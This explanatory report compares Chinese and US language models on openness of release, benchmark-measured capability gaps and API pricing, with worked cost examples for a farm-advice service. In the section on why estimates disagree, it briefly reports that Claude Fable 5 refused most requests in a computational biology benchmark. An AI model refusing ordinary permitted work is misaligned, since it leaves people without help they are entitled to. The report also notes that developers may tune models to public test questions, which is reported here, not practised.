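# Chinese and US Large Language Models: Access, Public Benefit and World Opinion

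## How Chinese and US labs build and release language models

A large language model is a program, trained on a vast amount of text, that produces text, computer code and other output in reply to a request. ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on one. Chinese companies let anyone download most of their strong models, while the US frontier labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. A health ministry choosing software for its clinics, or a legislator considering whether to restrict foreign models, has to judge which practice benefits the public more, and which members of the public it benefits. Much of that judgement depends on what a lab provides when it "releases" a model, which can mean several quite different things.

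### What training produces

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Labs measure their training data in tokens and usually bill business customers by the token.

Training then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero if that probability was one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The training behind Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, used 36 trillion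 tokens, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

Those internal numbers are called weights, or parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a finished model as "an enormous collection of numbers". The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

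The hardware needed to run a downloadable model depends heavily on the model's size. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes. The Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 of them just to hold the file. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model of around a billion weights can run on a smartphone with no connection to a server. Both models are free to download, but a village school could run only the smaller one.

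After this first, long stage of training, labs usually train the model further, or fine-tune it, on narrower material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's October 2026 model, K3.1 Pro, as Kimi K3 with much more of this later training. Most of it was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Moonshot did this across hundreds of fields of work at once.

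Outsiders can also train downloaded weights further, at a small fraction of the cost of starting from nothing. Developers call the result a derivative. The Chinese display maker BOE trained domestic open models on its own production-line data, and AI Singapore, a national programme, built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 on the Qwen models of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, used its R1 model this way to train a set of much smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, starting from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, from the US company Meta.

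### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The developer of a closed model keeps control of its weights. Customers use the model through a hosted service, which runs it on someone else's computers and returns only its answers. They reach the service through an app, a website or an API (the connection through which a customer's own software sends requests). Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models work this way. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places them at one end of a spectrum. At the other end are open-source models, whose developers publish the weights, information about the training data, and the training code. An outsider with enough money could in principle repeat the training and check whether it produces the same model.

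Open-weight models lie in between, and include nearly everything that officials and journalists call "open-source AI". Anyone may download the weights, run them on machines they own or rent (self-hosting), and train them further. Developers normally don't release the training data. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many people consider a model truly open source only if its developer also publishes the training data and code, and that few developers do so. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes both for its Olmo models.

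Published accounts often blur the difference between open-weight and open-source releases. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) says Moonshot unveiled "the full suite" of Kimi K3, but it lists only the weights, a technical report and key training infrastructure, not the data. People's Daily is clearer. It uses "open-source" in its headline but explains in the text that in AI the term mainly refers to open weights.

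Brookings defines open-weight models as those whose developers publish the weights but not the methods behind them. Several Chinese developers disclose more than that, though. Meinhardt and colleagues compared four model families at the end of 2025: Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 from Zhipu AI (which now calls itself Z.ai). In all four cases the developer published the weights, the architecture, code and a technical report, most of them within three weeks of launch. DeepSeek later added a peer-reviewed paper with a 12-page report on safety. Researchers can learn a good deal about the developers' methods from this material, but nobody outside the companies can search the training text for private records, propaganda or the answers to tests on which the models then score well. "We might not know what's in there," the Stanford computer scientist James Landay told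 Scientific American.

Most sizeable open-weight models are available both as a hosted service and as a download. Amazon offers its new Ergo model as a paid service on its cloud, and customers can also download the weights and run it themselves (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Sometimes the hosted version comes first. When Moonshot put K3.1 Pro, the strongest "open" Chinese model, on its API on 23 October 2026, it had only promised the weights (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). They had reached Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, by 5 November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*), so the model was in practice closed for nearly two weeks.

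DeepSeek has now turned this gap into policy. Rules it published on 3 December 2026 require the company to approve a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights separately, and approval of the first does not guarantee approval of the second (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models*, 2026). Openness is therefore best treated as a fact about a particular model on a particular date, rather than a fixed trait of a lab, let alone a country.

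### How the lead in open models moved to China

Chinese labs started out behind US labs and were not the first to release open-weight models. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models and the equipment used to make them. A month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had happened elsewhere, five years after their government had announced a comprehensive plan for AI. Chinese labs rushed to respond, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe how many of them started from the weights of Llama, which Meta first released in 2023.

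*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks the downloads and derivatives of about 1,500 open models and finds three phases. In the first, after ChatGPT's release, Europe led entirely because of Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, two models from the French startup Mistral. In the second, Meta took the lead with Llama 3, released in April 2024, and the more popular Llama 3.1, released that July. Developers liked the permissive licence and the choice of sizes, and by the second half of 2024 they usually built their own models on Llama.

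The third phase, the Chinese one, started earlier than most people remember. Lambert and Brand call Alibaba's release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 the pivotal moment, because developers then began to choose Qwen over Llama and Mistral as the starting point for their own work. The wider public paid more attention to DeepSeek, which released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its performance and low cost alarmed investors so much that Nvidia, the chipmaker, suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history.

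Chinese models were cheap partly because of the chip controls. Many Chinese developers use a design called "mixture of experts", in which the model uses only some of its weights for each token. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion at a time; Kimi K2 has a trillion and uses 32 billion. Such a model still needs enough memory to hold all its weights, but it does far less arithmetic per token, which suits a lab short of chips. Mistral used the design before DeepSeek, which contributed an especially effective version. R1 was not the best model for every purpose, but Meinhardt and colleagues think that users took to it and V3 because both were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough.

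The date when Chinese open models took the lead over US ones depends on the measure. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best Chinese open model passed the best US one in December 2024. Total downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of US ones only in the summer of 2025, and Qwen passed Llama that September. A lead in quality seems to take half a year or more to show up in downloads.

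The success of open models also changed minds in China. The search company Baidu had pursued closed models, and its chief executive had been one of the country's most outspoken supporters of them, but in June 2025 it released its Ernie 4.5 models openly.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and three days later had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. On 27 July it published the model's weights, which let other companies with spare hardware serve customers whom Moonshot could not. K3 was then the largest open-weight model in the world, and it came close to the best closed US models on many tests. In August, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

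### The main labs and what they release

More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish strong open models. Alibaba, a very large company with its own cloud business, can afford to build models of many sizes, from ones that fit on a phone to enormous ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are smaller and tend to concentrate on a single flagship model. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, while Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University and has received state money. Startups such as MiniMax and StepFun rank behind these four, as do big technology firms such as Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi.

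The three frontier labs lead US development, and two of them also publish open-weight models, OpenAI with its gpt-oss family and Google with its Gemma family. Among other US developers, Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models in the hope of selling more chips. Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, debuted in July 2026 with an open-weight model, Inkling. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo.

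The table sorts current models by the country of the lab and by whether the public can download the weights.

| | Open weights | Closed (hosted service only) |
|---|---|---|
| **US labs** | OpenAI's gpt-oss; Google's Gemma; Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra; Amazon's Ergo; Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI's GPT-6 models; Google's Gemini 4 models |
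| **Chinese labs** | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro; Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max; DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash; Zhipu's GLM 5.3 | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max |

Chinese labs also keep some models closed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 as a hosted service without releasing the weights, but promised that smaller Qwen4 models would be open. This was a return to its earlier practice of publishing the weights of its smaller models but not its largest, much as Google does with Gemma and Gemini. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max in August. It was the first model in Alibaba's top "Max" line to have its weights published, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the closed release as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but that is true only of the model just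 before it.

Zhipu, by contrast, has so far kept its flagships open. It opened GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and its shares jumped (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*). GLM 5.3 is also open.

### Two comparisons that look like one

Most commentary compares two opposite corners of that table, Chinese open-weight models and closed American ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* is typical, contrasting cheap, customisable Chinese models with America's "prestige models". The two groups differ in both country and openness. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is cheaper than Claude, weaker at some task, or more likely to answer a dangerous question, the cause might be that Moonshot is Chinese (with fewer chips, and under Chinese law), that the model's weights are public, or both.

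Comparing one model from each country can mislead, as results from Amazon (2026) show. Amazon tested several models on its own private programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85% of them, Ergo, a US open model, solved 65%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open model, solved 59%. About 20 points of the gap between Claude and Kimi therefore separate two US models, and only about 7 separate Ergo from Kimi (the figures are rounded). The 7-point gap is less reliable, because Amazon both wrote the tasks and built Ergo, and Kimi beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests in the same announcement.

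Even the 20 points don't isolate the effect of openness on a model, because OpenAI and Google deliberately keep their most capable systems closed. A comparison of open and closed US models therefore partly reflects which models the labs choose to sell rather than give away. No pair of models in the table differs only in openness, though two Alibaba flagships allow a somewhat cleaner comparison. They are the same size and came out three months apart, one open and one closed, but the newer one also has a new design.

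A model's country is not always clear either. Lambert and Brand assign each model by its developer's headquarters, which they admit is an imperfect proxy. Some of DeepSeek's smaller R1 models are built on Meta's Llama 3. Conversely, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) cites Nvidia's Nemotron as an example of US models trained partly on DeepSeek's outputs.

The table does not show who runs the computer a model is on, which also affects where users' data goes and which companies they depend on. A clinic that uses Moonshot's app sends its patients' details to Moonshot. If the clinic rents the same model from a US cloud company, the details go to that company, and if it runs the model on its own machines, they stay with the clinic. Users of a downloadable model can still depend on a foreign supplier. Huawei sells DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa,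 and a customer there relies on Huawei much as a ChatGPT user relies on OpenAI. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company based in New York, used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 to help analyse a break-in to its own systems. Zhipu had trained the model in China, and Nvidia had compressed it in the United States.

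## How far Chinese models trail US models

People who say that Chinese models are six months behind usually mean that the best Chinese model today does about as well on some test as the best US model did six months ago. The figure comes from one subtraction. Let D be the day on which a Chinese lab released a model, and T the first day on which a released US model scored at least as high on the same test. Then:

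gap = D − T

On 16 June 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, so the gap was 103 days, or 3.4 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the same gap for 23 open models, each the best open model at the time. The widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 at the end of 2024, and the narrowest was 2.2 months, for its V4 Pro in April 2026.

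### Kimi K3: 37 days or five months

Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to do better still in July 2026, when it trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same index. Fable 5 had launched 37 days before Kimi K3, and Sol 7 days before. Fable 5 was therefore the first US model to reach Kimi's score, and the formula gives a lag of 37 days.

Matching Kimi K3 to Fable 5 slightly understates the gap, because Fable 5 scored higher. The nearest US model below Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8, was 49 days old. Labs release models in jumps, so an exact match almost never exists, and an analyst has to use the model above, use the model below, or interpolate between them. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, interpolated and got a gap of 1.48 months. Curves fitted to each country's whole record gave 2.89 months, which suggests that Kimi K3 was either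 a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

Other estimates from that summer were much longer. scaling01 also placed Kimi K3 on a different index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and found it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the gap at four months at least and guessed six. At the other extreme, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on Arena votes, which had put Kimi K3 first in front-end coding (building web pages). Arena votes record which answers people prefer, so they can't reveal much about problems that the voters couldn't solve or check themselves.

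Moonshot's own figures already showed that Kimi K3's performance was uneven. The company published results on 35 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps by itself. None tested cybersecurity, and few tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

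### Putting many tests on one scale

Artificial Analysis averages its test scores using weights that its staff choose. Agent work and short programming tasks made up 58% of the total weight at the time, by scaling01's count, and Kimi K3 is good at both. Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) relies less on such choices. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams.

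Suppose two pupils sit different papers and both get 70%. Nobody can tell which pupil is better without knowing which paper was harder, and nobody can tell how hard a paper was without knowing how able the pupils were. Item response theory estimates both together. In its simplest form, each pupil has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

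p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88% if ability is two units higher and 12% if it is two units lower. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers. A question that everyone answers correctly adds almost no information about who is ablest, so easy tests lose their influence automatically. Epoch applies the idea to whole benchmarks and gives each a second number for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Models don't all need to have taken the same tests. On this scale, the first GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

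Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month gap depends on how Epoch defines "significantly." Epoch refitted its index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits, so an open model can qualify even if the other model is probably better. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be the higher of the two, the gap grew to six months.

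The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, runs from 148 to 159, which covers the range from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or more than eight months of US progress. The gap between models is less uncertain than this suggests, because errors in different models' scores tend to be correlated and Epoch compares models within the same resample. Still, a one-month difference between two published gaps means very little.

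Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

The seven-month lag for Chinese models and the four-month lag for open models are compatible. The country comparison includes 2023 and 2024, when Chinese labs were furthest behind, and it treats two models as equal only if they are within one point of each other. The two studies largely compare the same models, so their results don't show that openness sets a model back four months and being Chinese another three.

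### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five equally weighted fields and fitted the simple form of item response theory described above. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

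CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind US models, since its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In its technical report, DeepSeek had put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Some of CAISI's scores show why the two estimates differ by about six months.

| Test | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
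|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | Mostly not | 46% | 63% | 79% |

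### Why the estimates disagree

GLM-5.2 is the best case for comparing methods, because several evaluators tested it within weeks of its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers overall ability, while *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cybersecurity. AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, and "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The table below uses the same release date throughout and varies only the test.

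| Who estimated | What they measured | Closest US model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, the developer | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

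AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months combines its two rows. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer cyber ranges than short tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so the gap on cyber work had narrowed.

**Public and private tests.** DeepSeek V4 was within about five points of Opus 4.6 on three of the public tests, and beat it on one, but trailed by 16 and 17 points on the two tests whose tasks are all or mostly secret. One explanation is that developers of open models tune them to published tests by training on very similar tasks or on the test questions themselves. Epoch thinks something like this is plausible, and warns that its four-month estimate of the lag may therefore be too short.

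A second explanation is that the private tests are harder. When every model scores above 90% on a public test, the test can show little difference between them. The security puzzles support this explanation, since their tasks are public and DeepSeek V4 still trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points. So does a public test of writing working attacks on the Chrome browser's code. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 tries, whereas the strongest US models did so in 20 of 41 on average. Both explanations are probably partly right, and both imply that familiar public tests understate the gap.

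One drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't check them. Another is that an evaluator, to keep its questions secret, may avoid the developer's API and use another company's copy of the model, which might run badly. CAISI addressed the second problem by downloading the weights, running them on servers it controlled, and reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score before running its own tests.

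**Evaluators with a national interest.** CAISI is a US government body, so readers are right to ask whether national interest biases its results. However, it chose its benchmarks before seeing any scores. Its finding that GLM-5.2 resembled Opus 4.6 on cyber work also matches the result on short tasks from AISI, its British counterpart, though the two institutes cooperate closely. Epoch, which is not a government body, estimates a lag of six months under its stricter rule, slightly less than CAISI's eight.

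CAISI switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which makes the gap wider than it is for ordinary users, who can't buy those versions. Fable 5 refused most of the requests in a computational biology benchmark, thezvi reports, while Kimi K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on it.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. This is consistent with a lag of several months. If scores on a test rise by half a percent a month, for example, a model 3% behind is six months behind.

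**Effort settings.** Many current models let the user choose how much intermediate reasoning they write before answering. Moonshot ran all of Kimi K3's published tests at the maximum setting, and thezvi notes that this typically took many more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol used on similar tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that K3's successor produced 150 million output tokens in the firm's tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. High effort probably makes Kimi look somewhat closer to the frontier than it is in everyday use. It can't explain the eight-month lag CAISI found, because CAISI ran both Chinese and US models at their top settings and controlled how many tokens they could use.

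**Models that US labs have not released.** The formula counts only public models, so it excludes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger relative of Fable 5. Anthropic's staff had access from 24 February 2026, and a restricted programme of outside users had access from 7 April. It seems very likely that Mythos Preview would have scored at least as high as Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. If so, a US lab had matched Kimi K3's score 100 days before Kimi K3 appeared, or 142 days before if staff access counts. The gap would then be three to five months instead of 37 days, which would resolve most of the disagreement over Kimi K3.

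Mythos Preview hardly changes the measured gap, D − T, on Epoch's index, because public US models had already reached Kimi K3's score by early March. It does change the forecast of how long Chinese labs will need to match the best current US model. Extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after its limited release, with a plausible range from late December 2026 to June 2027.

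### The gap in December 2026

For a few days in October, Chinese labs looked closer to US labs than ever. Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Willison noted that no open-weight model had come so close to the top before. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's latest models among those Kimi overtook.

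By 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. A run of new US models had raised the best US score by 7 points in a little over a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1. Artificial Analysis had also moved to a new version of its index, so the 47 isn't comparable with October's 55.

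The new version gives 60% of its weight to questions that are not public and 55% to complex agent tasks. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 had already done worst on these two kinds of test. The gap on the new index was about 12 points even before the latest US releases, compared with 3 on the old index in late October. Some of the sudden fall is therefore a correction, because the old index had overrated Chinese models. Huxiu attributes the remaining 6 points, which are new, partly to a chip shortage in China and partly to US labs using their own models to speed up research. Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1%.

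Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Together with CAISI's earlier estimates of six and eight months, this makes six to nine months a fair estimate for hard and unfamiliar work at the end of 2026. The gap on routine programming and textbook questions is smaller, and on some tests it is too small to measure. Chinese labs release flagship models only every few months. The lag grows by a day each day between releases and will shrink suddenly with the next strong one, as it did with Kimi K3.

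### When the gap matters to a user

How much the eight-month gap matters to a user depends on how often DeepSeek's model already succeeds at their task. Item response theory gives a rough estimate from CAISI's ability scores for DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5. If DeepSeek's model solves some kind of task 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.9% of the time, and hardly any user would notice. If DeepSeek's model succeeds 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. If DeepSeek's model succeeds only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 60% of the time, which is enough to change what the user can do with it.

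Small differences in reliability grow over long tasks. An agent that must get 32 steps right in a row, with no chance to repair a mistake, finishes about 72% of the time if it is 99% reliable at each step, and about 97% of the time if it is 99.9% reliable. Real agents correct some of their errors, so this overstates the effect, but the pattern fits the British and American testers' results on a simulated 32-step attack, where Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. A person who checks each step removes much of the difference, so the gap matters less to people who want help with a job than to those who want to hand over all of it.

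How much the gap matters also depends on which model the user would otherwise choose, and many people don't use the best US model. CAISI gave GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, a score of 749, a little below DeepSeek V4's 800, so by this measure someone choosing between the two loses nothing by taking the Chinese one. Any of these models may well be good enough to give a teacher feedback on pupils' essays or draft a clinic's letters from notes, although neither CAISI nor AISI has tested those jobs.

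By contrast, people who defend computer systems benefit from a long gap. AISI describes the four to seven months as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to put basic protections in place now.

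## What the models cost to use

When a slightly older model can do the work well, people often choose based on price. Apps are free or charge a monthly fee, APIs charge per token, and self-hosting requires buying or renting hardware.

Chinese and US app subscriptions cost about the same. Claude Pro costs $20 a month and Google's Gemini plan $19.99, according to CloudZero, a firm that tracks cloud spending. Moonshot's Kimi plans cost $19, $39, $99 and $199 when paid monthly. Google's higher-level AI Ultra plan starts at about $99.99, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). Free versions matter more to most of the public, but some free access is given in exchange for data. Google uses what people send through the free tier of its API to improve its products, but not what paying customers send.

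### A farm-advice service on an API

A charity can't run a public service through one person's subscription, so it would use an API. Suppose it answers one million farmers' questions a month. For each one, its software sends the model 1,500 tokens (roughly 1,100 words), made up of the question, the local forecast and a page from a crop manual. The model writes back 500 tokens, or about 375 words. Over a month the service sends 1,500 million tokens and receives 500 million. Companies quote prices per million tokens and charge more for output than for input, so:

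monthly bill = 1,500 × input price + 500 × output price

The table applies this to list prices from late 2026. The US figures come from the price pages of OpenAI, Anthropic (*Claude Fable 5.2*) and Google (Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*). The DeepSeek figures come from DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

| Model | Open weights? | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
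|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | No | $8.00 | $40.00 | $32,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | No | $4.00 | $20.00 | $16,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | No | $2.00 | $10.00 | $8,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | Yes | $0.30 | $1.20 | $1,050 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Yes | $0.15 | $0.60 | $525 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | $0.10 | $0.50 | $400 |

DeepSeek's model costs about a sixtieth as much as the best US models, but the cheapest model in the table, Luna, is American and closed. The same company sells Astra, one of the most expensive. Switching from Astra to Luna cuts the bill 80-fold, while choosing between Luna and DeepSeek changes it by less than a third. The technology chief of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. That difference is as much between large and small models as between countries.

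Luna and V4.1 Flash may not be equally good. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that, in DeepSeek's own results, V4.1 Flash beats Kimi K3 on every agent and coding test where both have scores. Luna is the cheapest model OpenAI sells and probably would not do as well. The charity would need to try both on real questions from farmers.

Whether a top model is worth $32,000 depends on how harmful wrong answers are. If Fable 5.2 got one more question in a hundred right than DeepSeek's model, the charity would avoid 10,000 wrong answers a month for an extra $31,475, or about $3.15 each. That is a low price for preventing a wrong answer about how much pesticide to spray, but a high one for a wrong answer about when the market opens. If the difference were one question in a thousand, each avoided mistake would cost over $31.

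Most customers can pay less than the list price. When many requests begin with the same text, the company running the model can store its work on that text and charge much less for reading it again. If 1,200 of the 1,500 input tokens were repeated instructions and manual pages, the bill would fall to about $22,900 on Astra, $350 on DeepSeek and $290 on Luna. OpenAI also takes 30% off some requests that can wait up to two hours, which would suit a farmer choosing seed for next season but not one with a sick cow.

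DeepSeek doubles its prices on weekdays during Beijing working hours, from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. The second period is 09:00 to 13:00 in Nairobi, so a Kenyan service would pay double for much of its busiest time. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, from $0.75 to $1.50 for input and from $3.75 to $7.50 for output. The farm service would pay $3,000 in December and $6,000 in January for the same work.

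Through the API, $20 buys about 625 questions of this size to Fable 5.2, or about 20 a day for a month. Claude Pro includes the same model for $20 a month, so it is a better deal for a person who asks more questions than that and stays within the plan's usage limits.

### What a finished task costs

The cost of using a model depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the list price per token. Companies charge for a reasoning model's intermediate steps as output. If V4.1 Flash wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each 500-token reply, the farm service's off-peak bill would rise from $525 to $1,725. OpenAI tells its business customers that a higher effort setting can raise the total cost without changing the price per token. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, published by the customer-service software company eesel, concludes that the effort setting affects the bill more than the choice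 of model does.

Chinese models can lose part of their price advantage by writing more tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as the median comparable model in the Artificial Analysis tests, so it would have to charge 42% less per output token to cost the same. US labs now advertise models that use fewer tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* makes a similar claim about those models.

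CAISI measured the effect by comparing the average cost of tasks that both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini solved. It chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only US model that performed about as well as DeepSeek and didn't cost much more per token. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

That could not be worked out from the list prices. DeepSeek then charged $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output, and OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. On the farm service's mix of tokens, DeepSeek would have been 29% more expensive. It probably did better on cost in CAISI's tests partly because agents resend the growing conversation to the model at every step, and DeepSeek charged about a fifth as much as OpenAI for this repeated input.

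CAISI's method has a blind spot, because it counts only tasks that both models solved. A customer pays for the failures too:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

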